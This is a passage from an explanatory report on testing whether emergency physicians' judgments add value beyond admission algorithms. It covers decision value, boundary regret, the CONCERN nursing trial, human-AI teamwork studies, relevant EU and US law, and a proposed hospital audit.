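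At an R of 50 or 99, the physician's information about the 100 identical patients has no value, because a 12% risk is far too high for discharge. The physicians in the bleeding study seem to have been much more selective, since only about 3% of the patients they sent home had a recorded adverse outcome. The matched pairs give a rough estimate of a 2% risk for discharged patients and 30% for matching admitted ones. At those risks, the physician's decision would have value at any R from about 2.3 to 49. The objection is therefore weaker for these physicians than for the one in the invented example, although their information might still be worthless to a hospital that discharged only patients with a risk of 1% or less.

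R can also differ between patients. Laine and colleagues advise physicians to consider a patient's age, other illnesses, social support and access to care after discharge, and say that patients' preferences should influence the threshold. A frail man who lives alone may have the same risk of bleeding as another patient, but a bleed at home would be worse for him.

### Decision value and boundary regret

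The same calculation works for any set of actions and costs. Let p be the risk based on the features, and pₕ the risk after the hospital also hears the expert's judgment, h. Let C(a, p) be the average cost of action a for a patient with risk p. The *decision value* of the expert's judgment is the amount by which it lowers the cost of the best available action:

decision value = minₐ C(a, p) − E[minₐ C(a, pₕ)]

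Here minₐ means the lowest cost among the available actions, and E is the average over the judgments the expert might give.

Let a₀ be the cheapest action based on the features alone. Shah and colleagues define the *boundary regret* of a judgment as the extra cost of sticking to a₀ after hearing it:

boundary regret of h = C(a₀, pₕ) − minₐ C(a, pₕ)

Let a₀ be the best action before the expert's judgment is known. The boundary regret of keeping a₀ is zero if it is still the best action after the judgment, and positive if the judgment has moved the risk across a threshold. Shah and colleagues prove that decision value equals the average boundary regret. They work with rewards instead of costs, but the result is the same.

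The proof relies on two facts. First, the updated risks average out to the original one. For the 100 patients, 83% have a risk of 46% and 17% have a risk of 12%, which gives 40% overall. Second, the cost of a fixed action is a straight-line function of the risk, so its average over the updated risks equals its cost at the original risk:

E[C(a₀, pₕ)] = C(a₀, p) = minₐ C(a, p)

Subtracting E[minₐ C(a, pₕ)] from the first and last expressions gives average boundary regret on one side and decision value on the other.

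At R = 5, a₀ is admission. If the physician would also admit the patient, the regret is zero. If the physician would send the patient home, the average loss is 15/17 from admission and 10/17 from discharge, so the regret is 5/17. This happens for 17 patients in 100, so the total regret per 100 patients is five units, as before.

An expert therefore has no decision value if no judgment the expert might give would make a different action the better choice, however much those judgments improve the predictions. Shah and colleagues checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean. They describe the identity as a form of a classical result about the value of information. They add a way to estimate that value for each case and each human reader, so that a hospital can decide which cases to send for review.

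The hypothesis behind ExpertTest, conditional independence, is false exactly when physicians' decisions would have value at some R, though not necessarily at the hospital's. If physicians add nothing, pₕ always equals p, and their decisions have no value at any R. If they add something for patients with certain features, pₕ is sometimes above p and sometimes below it for those patients, so their decisions have value when the threshold is at or near p.

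### Three cost schemes for the same X-rays

Shah and colleagues tested their argument on chest X-rays, using a public image model and five radiologists. The radiologists had checked 500 images for five findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. Each combination of radiologist and finding is a *reader-task pair*, which makes 25 pairs. For each pair, the finding counted as present in an image if at least three of the other four radiologists had said it was.

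The researchers used 30% of the images to adjust the model's probabilities and the rest, about 350 per pair, for the analysis. For each image, they estimated the probability of the finding before and after taking the radiologist's answer into account. They used these estimates to calculate the *predictive gain* (how much the answer improved the forecast) and the boundary regret. They measured the correlation between the two across the images in each pair.

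They did this under three cost schemes. The images, the model and the radiologists' answers stayed the same.

| Cost scheme | Threshold | Average correlation between predictive gain and boundary regret | Pairs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 1/2 | +0.48 | 25 of 25 |
| Missed finding five times as bad | 1/6 | −0.05 | 15 of 25 |
| False alarm five times as bad | 5/6 | −0.11 | 0 of 7 |

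Under the scheme that treated false alarms and misses as equally bad, the radiologists tended to be most valuable where they improved the forecast most. Under the other two schemes, that relationship disappeared. When false alarms were five times as bad as misses, the model seldom gave a probability near the threshold of 5/6, so the radiologist's answer could rarely change the decision. In 18 of the 25 pairs, the estimated decision value was zero for every image, so the correlation could be calculated only for the other seven. Among the tenth of images on which the radiologist and the model disagreed most, an average of 97% had no estimated decision value under this scheme, compared with 11% when the two errors were equally bad.

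Even with a correlation near zero, the radiologists' answers improved many decisions when missed findings were five times as bad, but predictive gain was a poor guide to which ones. The figure of −0.05 is also fragile. When Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with six versions of the model and eight radiologists, which gave 240 pairs, the three correlations became +0.47, +0.20 and −0.06. The correlation was still clearly highest when both kinds of error counted equally, but the evidence that it turns negative under the other weightings is weak.

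### Choosing which images to review

Suppose a hospital can have radiologists review only a fifth of its images. It must choose which ones before anyone reads them, so it cannot base the choice on the radiologists' answers. For each image, Shah and colleagues estimated how likely the radiologist was to give each answer and how much that answer would be worth. Their method selects for review the images with the highest expected boundary regret.

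They compared it with several alternatives. One picks the images whose probabilities are closest to the threshold, without considering what the radiologist might add. Another picks the images where the radiologist's answer should add the most predictive information, regardless of costs. The table shows the average gain per image when radiologists review 20% of images. Under equal costs, a correct answer earns one point. Under each of the other schemes, one kind of correct answer earns five points, so gains can't be compared across columns.

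| How the hospital chooses images | Both errors equally bad | Missed finding five times as bad | False alarm five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected boundary regret | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.003 |
| Closest to the threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.003 |
| Most predictive information | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.000 |
| At random | 0.076 | 0.109 | 0.001 |

Choosing images by predictive information was a little better than choosing at random, which supports the main objection. But most of the improvement from boundary regret came from picking images close to the threshold. When missed findings and false alarms were equally bad, boundary regret did better than this simpler rule in 22 of the 25 pairs and worse in one. When missed findings were five times as bad as false alarms, the two rules tied in 18 pairs. When false alarms were five times as bad as missed findings, hardly any review was worthwhile,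 however the hospital chose the images.

The size of these gains suggests that the model was weak. When both kinds of error counted equally, reviewing a random half of the images raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, so reviewing all of them would raise it by about 40. The model alone can therefore have been right no more than about 60% of the time. Some of the gain may not have come from the radiologists. The researchers adjusted the model's probabilities by scaling their log odds, which cannot correct probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. The regression that adds the radiologist's answer can also correct this error, but only for reviewed images.

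Errors in the estimated probabilities matter most near a threshold. In a simulation with accurate enough estimates, Shah and colleagues' method never found decision value where there was none, even when the simulated expert was highly informative. Shah and colleagues then multiplied or divided the odds in one set of estimates by about 2.7. In some settings this did not increase false findings, but in others the method found decision value in 23% to 51% of the cases that had none. The same error can also hide real value. If it raised the estimated risk of the physician's 17 low-risk patients from 12% to 27%, a hospital with an R of 5 would conclude that it should admit them all.

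The researchers describe decision value as an upper limit. To obtain it, a hospital also needs staff to act correctly on the physician's judgment, and it must pay for the physician's time. At R = 5, consulting the physician about all 100 identical patients would not be worthwhile if it cost more than five units.

### How much one agent adds to another

Guo and colleagues propose a closely related measure, the *agent-complementary information value*. An agent here is a person, an algorithm or a team of both. Let B(S) be the best average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with information S. If D stands for one agent's decisions and V for some further signal, the measure is

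B(D and V) − B(D)

At R = 5, an ideal decision-maker who knows only the algorithm's recommendation for the 100 patients incurs a loss of 60. Knowing the physician's decisions as well reduces the loss to 55, so those decisions are worth five units. The measure can also show how much information an algorithm adds to physicians' decisions.

To estimate it, an analyst trains two models to predict the outcome, one from D and the other from D and V. The analyst then finds the best action under each model's predictions and compares the average payoffs.

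Guo and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts which algorithm helps people most. They asked 421 participants to guess the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, from six facts, then to revise their guesses after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Two of the facts, the year of remodeling and the quality of the materials, were labeled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and had altered values, so participants could make little use of them. One algorithm used all six facts, with noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four that participants could understand. Both were off by a little over 14% on average, but the first could add considerably more to people's guesses.

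The first algorithm, which the measure had identified as having more to add to people's guesses, reduced participants' errors by 6.2 percentage points. The second reduced them by 6.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). When participants saw no explanation of the predictions, the second algorithm did slightly better. The first was clearly ahead (6.9 points against 5.3) only when the display also highlighted the facts through which the algorithm added information to people's guesses.

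People made poor use of an algorithm's information in another dataset too. Participants judged whether videos were fake, then could revise their answers after seeing a model's prediction. Guo and colleagues estimate that the model's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and participants' first answers about 15%. Their revised answers contained only about 30%.

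### Who sets the costs

Alur and colleagues showed that ExpertTest gives the same result at any R. This is an advantage when a hospital wants to know whether its algorithm is missing information, but the hospital cannot tell from the result whether that information is worth obtaining.

Calculating decision value requires a figure for R, and a wrong figure can lead to serious harm. A hospital that judges its decisions by accuracy in effect sets R at 1, so it would send all 100 identical patients home without consulting the physician. If a missed case is actually five times as bad as a needless admission, the 40 missed cases would amount to 200 units of harm, compared with 60 for admitting everyone and 55 for following the physician.

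Shah and colleagues measured a similar effect on the X-rays. They chose images for review as if a missed finding and a false alarm were equally bad, then evaluated the decisions as if a missed finding were five times as bad. When radiologists could review up to 20% of images, none of the images chosen with equal weights would have been chosen with the correct ones, and using equal weights lost about a third of the possible gain. When they could review up to 50%, it lost about half, and the hospital would have done better to choose images at random.

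The losses may fall mainly on particular groups of patients. If most patients in a group have a risk of around 17%, a scheme with a threshold of 50% will rarely send them for review, even though a physician's opinion might change the right decision for many of them under a threshold of 1/6. Shah and colleagues recommend checking, before such a score is used, which groups would lose human review.

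People who cannot agree on R may still agree on a range, and a hospital can calculate decision value across that range, as in the table for the 100 patients. If everyone puts R between 2 and 6, the physician's information about those patients is worth having. If everyone puts it above 10, the hospital can admit them all without asking the physician.

Guo and colleagues use the same idea to compare signals when it is unclear how much harm each kind of error does. For a yes-or-no outcome, if one signal is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is at least as valuable in any decision about that outcome. They compared their five X-ray models at thresholds one percentage point apart and found that one model added more to radiologists' reports than the other four at every threshold they checked. In many comparisons, no signal will be the most valuable at every threshold. For example,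 one physician may be better at recognizing patients who can safely go home and another at spotting those in immediate danger. Which physician is more valuable then depends on R.

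## What does the evidence imply for automating emergency admissions?

Even if a hospital finds that its physicians add valuable information, it still has to decide how to use that information. Physicians could keep making the decisions, advise an algorithm that makes them, or supply facts as inputs to the algorithm. The choice matters because people working with algorithms often do worse than the better of the two would alone.

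### What a test result justifies

If ExpertTest rejects the null hypothesis, replacing the physicians with an algorithm limited to the tested features would lose information. That is a reason to keep using the information, but not necessarily to have physicians make every decision. If the missing information is mostly whether the patient takes a blood thinner, a nurse with a checklist could collect it. In the bleeding study, the rejection is mainly evidence against algorithms limited to the score's nine inputs.

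Suppose instead that the test does not reject, and that the hospital had enough loss-changing pairs to detect a useful amount of expertise. That removes one argument against automation, but others remain. Alur and colleagues warn that their results should "not be taken as *recommending* the automation of a given forecasting task". The test concerns only accuracy, while a hospital may also care about fairness or simplicity, and there are often ethical reasons to prefer a human decision-maker. For example, a family whose relative was sent home and died may reasonably expect someone to explain the decision and answer for it.

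Failing to reject the null hypothesis would not show that the algorithm is fair either. If uninsured patients more often go to a different hospital when they bleed again, the first hospital's records will miss more of their bleeds, and an algorithm trained on those records will underestimate their risk. The test would not detect that a physician had recognized this risk, because the recorded outcomes would be wrong.

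Circumstances also change, so physicians who added nothing to a score ten years ago may add something today. For example, the share of patients on anticoagulants more than doubled between the two UK audits, so a form that did not ask about these drugs left out more information in the later period.

### Four ways to use what physicians know

| Approach | What the physician does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
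| Override | Sees the algorithm's recommendation and can reject it | May reject good recommendations and accept bad ones |
| Selected cases | Decides for some groups of patients, while the algorithm decides for the rest | The record does not identify everyone who needs a physician |
| Formula | Gives a judgment on every patient, which a formula combines with the features | Saves little of the physician's time |
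| New feature | Records particular facts or observations for the algorithm to use | The form covers only what its designers thought to ask |

Overriding is the easiest to introduce because the physician keeps the final say. Whether it helps depends on which recommendations physicians reject. Suppose an algorithm recommends discharge for 100 matching patients, ten of whom will have an adverse outcome, but physicians admit 20 of the 100. If they chose those 20 at random, they would catch two of the ten on average. If they catch six, they are using real information, but they also admit 14 patients needlessly. The overrides are worthwhile if a missed case is more than 14/6, or about 2.3, times as bad as a needless admission.

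Sending only selected cases to physicians saves the most staff time. However, one of the two policies from the reanalysis of the bleeding data automated few decisions, and the other missed too many adverse outcomes.

A formula lets the physician's opinion change the estimated risk without settling the decision. This suits experts who have information the algorithm lacks but use it poorly, like the forecaster whose reports improved the algorithm's predictions even though they had twice the algorithm's error. A formula can also correct for a physician who admits nearly everyone. But the hospital has to estimate the formula's weights from past cases, and those weights may become wrong if physicians answer differently once they know a formula will use their answers.

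If a hospital adds features that record what physicians know, their private information becomes part of X. For gastrointestinal bleeding, physicians might record on a form whether the patient takes an anticoagulant, whether anyone is at home, and how ill the patient looks on a scale of 0 to 10. The hospital can then repeat ExpertTest with these features included to see how much of the physicians' advantage the form has captured.

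### Turning nurses' concern into data

A large trial has tested a system that gets its information this way. Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change. They may notice that the patient is paler, slightly confused, or slower to recover after being turned in bed. They write these concerns in many different parts of the record, but colleagues rarely look at the entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*.

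The CONCERN early warning system looks for signs of this worry in how nurses document their work. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient checks on them more often and writes more than hospital policy requires. A machine-learning model uses these patterns to estimate every hour whether the patient will deteriorate within the next 24 hours, and the system shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red icon. Nurses don't have to fill in an extra form or state a prediction.

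*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a year-long trial at four hospitals in two US health systems. The researchers randomly assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to show the icon and another 37 to continue usual care. The results, later published in *Nature Medicine*, cover 60,893 hospital stays.

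| | CONCERN | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | Risk 35.6% lower |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | Risk 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | Risk 24.9% higher |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 8.6% shorter |

The differences in risk are adjusted for age, other illnesses and similar factors, so they do not exactly match the raw percentages. Rossetti and colleagues report that the stay was 11.2% shorter, but their averages and adjusted ratio both give 8.6%. They found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions. NEJM Journal Watch puts the benefit at one death avoided for every 250 patients.

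The additional transfers to intensive care may be part of how the system works, because the team can act sooner. They also complicate the count of deaths, because the analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event in hospital. A patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and later died there is not among the 181. This probably explains little of the lower count of deaths. The adjusted figures imply about 100 additional transfers and about 100 fewer counted deaths, so nearly all of the additional patients transferred would have had to die to account for the difference.

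The trial shows that a hospital can collect clinicians' unspoken judgment and use it to help patients. How much of the benefit came from the nurses' information is unclear, because the comparison group received usual care rather than a similar alert based only on vital signs and laboratory results. The trial also has limited bearing on emergency admissions, since the icon appears only after a patient has been in hospital for 24 hours. Rossetti and colleagues plan to extend the system to emergency departments.

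CONCERN also depends on nurses still deciding for themselves whom to watch. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. If a hospital cut its nursing staff because the system worked well, or made every nurse document at fixed intervals, the signal would weaken or disappear.

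### Why teams waste information

Many hospitals would start by showing physicians the algorithm's output and letting them decide. Researchers have studied this arrangement more than any other, and the results are discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.27 on decision tasks.

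The average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both people and the AI system by 0.46 standard deviations when people were the better of the two, but fell short of the AI system by 0.54 when the AI system was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single set of experiments.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
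| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

These findings suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the algorithm. People who are bad at it may overrule correct advice. On the hotel reviews, participants would have done better by accepting all of the AI system's answers.

More capable AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on people working with generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier study. The combination of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this could reflect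 other differences between the experiments. The AI agents may also have made mistakes when extracting data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are therefore a reason for caution about giving people an algorithm's advice and letting them override it. They are weaker evidence against formulas that combine human and algorithmic judgments, or against algorithms that use what clinicians record.

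In real bail decisions, judges often override an algorithm's recommendation, perhaps because of something they noticed in court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen the cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

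Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the more successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the more successful judges used it well. The study covered just 62 judges, so these differences are tentative.

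A hospital that wanted to let only its best 10% of physicians override the algorithm would probably not have enough data from one condition to identify them. Physicians in the bleeding study discharged only about 500 patients in five years. If 50 physicians had shared those discharges equally, each would have had ten.

Advice can also have little effect on decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a randomized trial with 1,891 cases in which judges who received an algorithm's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who received none. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) reports that hospital clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Busy staff who see the same alert repeatedly may dismiss it by habit, so an override need not reflect anything they know about the patient.

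Some overrides reflect real knowledge. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of child-welfare hotlines in which workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the computer had displayed the wrong one, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In another study the paper describes, workers' judgment narrowed the gap between Black and white children in the share of reports sent for investigation, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. A hospital that allows overrides should therefore check who benefits from them.

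### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a physician who takes an algorithm seriously can misuse it by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of an adverse outcome before the physician learns anything specific. The physician then sees melena and a low hemoglobin, which together multiply the odds by four and raise the risk to 31%. A score based on the same two facts then gives a warning, which adds no new information. If the physician treats the warning as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, the estimated risk rises to 64%.

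Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define *overlap* as the share of the algorithm's information that the person already has. In their model, people who double-count shared evidence still do better with advice if the overlap is below one half. If it is above one half, advice from a weak algorithm makes them do worse.

For example, suppose the overlap is two-thirds, and that what the physician learns about a patient is as precise as what was known about such patients in advance. Amin and colleagues define *precision* as one divided by the variance of the information's error. Their formulas then give three ranges.

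| Algorithm's precision relative to the physician's | Lowest average error |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Physician alone |
| 0.67 to about 1.11 | Physician with the algorithm |
| Above about 1.11 | Algorithm alone |

If the overlap were above three-quarters, the physician with the algorithm would never be the best choice.

ExpertTest can therefore correctly reject the null hypothesis even when a hospital would do better to use the algorithm alone. In the third range, the physician still has information that the algorithm lacks, and someone who combined the two perfectly would always benefit from it. But the harm from double-counting outweighs the benefit of that information. Amin and colleagues conclude that better training, better displays, and algorithms designed to predict what people miss could make teams worthwhile for longer. For example, a hospital could list the facts behind a score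 so that physicians can see which ones they have already considered. The model is theoretical, though, and nobody has yet measured the overlap for emergency admissions.

Physicians may also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Most of the experiments were not designed to help participants learn, but those that told participants the correct outcomes showed somewhat better human–AI teamwork. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with good results when participants also received this feedback, and with bad results otherwise. Emergency physicians may never hear what happened to the patients they sent home, so a hospital that introduces an algorithm should consider reporting outcomes to its staff.

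### Why a test result expires

AI systems in 2026 can read notes and images and ask patients questions. Each new source of information moves facts from U to X, so a hospital has to repeat the test when it changes the system. Amin and colleagues similarly argue that overlap should stay roughly stable while an algorithm gets better at using the same sources, but can change when the algorithm gains new ones.

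Retesting is still necessary even though the new systems are accurate. Microsoft's MAI-DxO and the language model tested on real emergency records in 2026 did very well against physicians, but the studies of these systems did not measure what a physician could add to the system's answer. An analyst could test this by running the narrower version of ExpertTest with the system's own risk estimate as X.

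If an algorithm makes all the admission decisions, the hospital no longer collects physicians' decisions and can't retest whether they add information beyond the algorithm. It can keep testing by asking physicians to examine a random sample of patients and record what they would have done.

Such a sample would also avoid a problem with the bleeding study, in which admission may have led to some of the recorded adverse outcomes. If admission follows a fixed rule based on X, two patients with the same features are either both admitted or both sent home, whatever the physician thinks, so admission could not create a link between the physician's opinion and the outcome. In practice, physicians would have to be free to override the rule when they believed a patient was in danger, and each override would bring back some of the problem.

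### Recording the decision before showing the output

Physicians should record their own judgment before they see the algorithm's recommendation, since seeing it can make the test overstate or miss what they know. Suppose the hospital's system reads the medication list, but an analyst tests the physicians using only the nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Physicians who copy the system will appear to know which patients take blood thinners. If the analyst instead includes everything the system reads, physicians who copy it will make the same decision for any two matching patients. Swapping those decisions will not change the loss, so the test will miss anything else the physicians know.

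How strongly an algorithm's output influences people depends on the setting. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Lee and colleagues found almost no such effect in a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They built two similarly accurate models and randomly chose which one's score the admissions officers saw. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, but applicants were not noticeably more likely to get in when officers saw the higher score.

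The difference may be because the judges received an explicit recommendation, while the admissions officers saw a rough score from 1 to 10 alongside essays and letters. An emergency system that displays "discharge" is probably closer to what the judges saw. A hospital cannot know in advance how its physicians will react to such a system, but it can avoid having to guess by recording their judgment before showing them the recommendation.

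Another option is to withhold the output at random. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians chose treatments for four to six difficult written cases. They received AI advice on all but one, which the researchers picked at random. Without advice, physicians made the best choice 47.1% of the time, which gave the researchers a baseline. With real patients, a hospital could do this only while it was uncertain whether the advice helped.

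### What the law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk. It allows them but requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. EU data-protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, with some exceptions.

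Most of the Act's rules for listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for those uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software that helps decide on admission may fall into both categories, so a hospital needs to check which dates are in force for its system.

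In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images, and it must support a health professional and let them review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them. A score that lists its nine inputs and their points could meet these conditions, but a system that reads scans or admits or discharges patients by itself could not. Adding inputs such as scans can therefore change a system's legal status as well as the result of ExpertTest.

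Neither law requires a hospital to test whether its physicians add information. A person who oversees a triage system from a screen may satisfy a requirement for human oversight without learning anything about the patient that is not already in the system's data.

### An audit that a hospital could run

1. **Define the decision.** The hospital writes down which patients the audit covers, what the algorithm will know at the moment of decision, and which outcomes would justify admission. It separates facts recorded before a physician saw the patient from tests and treatments that a physician ordered.

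2. **Agree on the costs and the sample size.** Clinicians, managers and patients settle on a range for how much worse a missed case is than a needless admission. The analyst then estimates how many patients the test needs. About 40 loss-changing pairs give an 80% chance of detecting physicians who are right in 70% of such pairs. If 4.4% of matched pairs change the loss, as in the bleeding study, that takes about 900 pairs, or 1,800 patients who can be matched.

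3. **Record the physician's judgment first.** Before seeing any output, the physician enters a decision, a percentage risk and a brief reason. The computer locks these answers and then displays the recommendation. The physician makes a final decision, which the hospital stores separately.

4. **Follow every patient.** The hospital looks for deaths and for readmissions anywhere, using insurance claims or phone calls. Reviewers who do not know the physician's decision judge whether each patient had an outcome that justified admission. They also look for discharged patients who would have had a procedure if a specialist had seen them.

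5. **Run the test.** An analyst who cannot see decisions or outcomes pairs patients from the same hospital and year who match on the algorithm's inputs. With too many inputs to match, the analyst uses the algorithm's risk estimate or a model-based test. The report gives the number of pairs in which physicians were right and wrong, with a confidence interval as well as a p-value.

6. **Find out what the physicians knew.** Clinicians read the charts and the recorded reasons for all the loss-changing pairs. If the same fact keeps appearing, such as an anticoagulant, the hospital adds it to the form and repeats the test on new patients.

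7. **Estimate what the information is worth.** The analyst calculates decision value over the agreed range of costs, subtracts the cost of the physicians' time, and checks whether any group of patients would lose a valuable review.

8. **Compare complete systems.** The hospital compares physicians alone, the algorithm alone, physicians with the algorithm's advice, and a formula that uses both. It does this on patients who played no part in the earlier steps. For the most promising options, it randomly assigns shifts or departments, as the CONCERN trial did with wards, and counts deaths, missed cases and needless admissions.

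9. **Keep testing.** After choosing a system, the hospital continues to collect independent judgments on a random sample of patients. It repeats the test whenever the algorithm gains new inputs, the guidelines change, or the hospital starts to see different kinds of patients.
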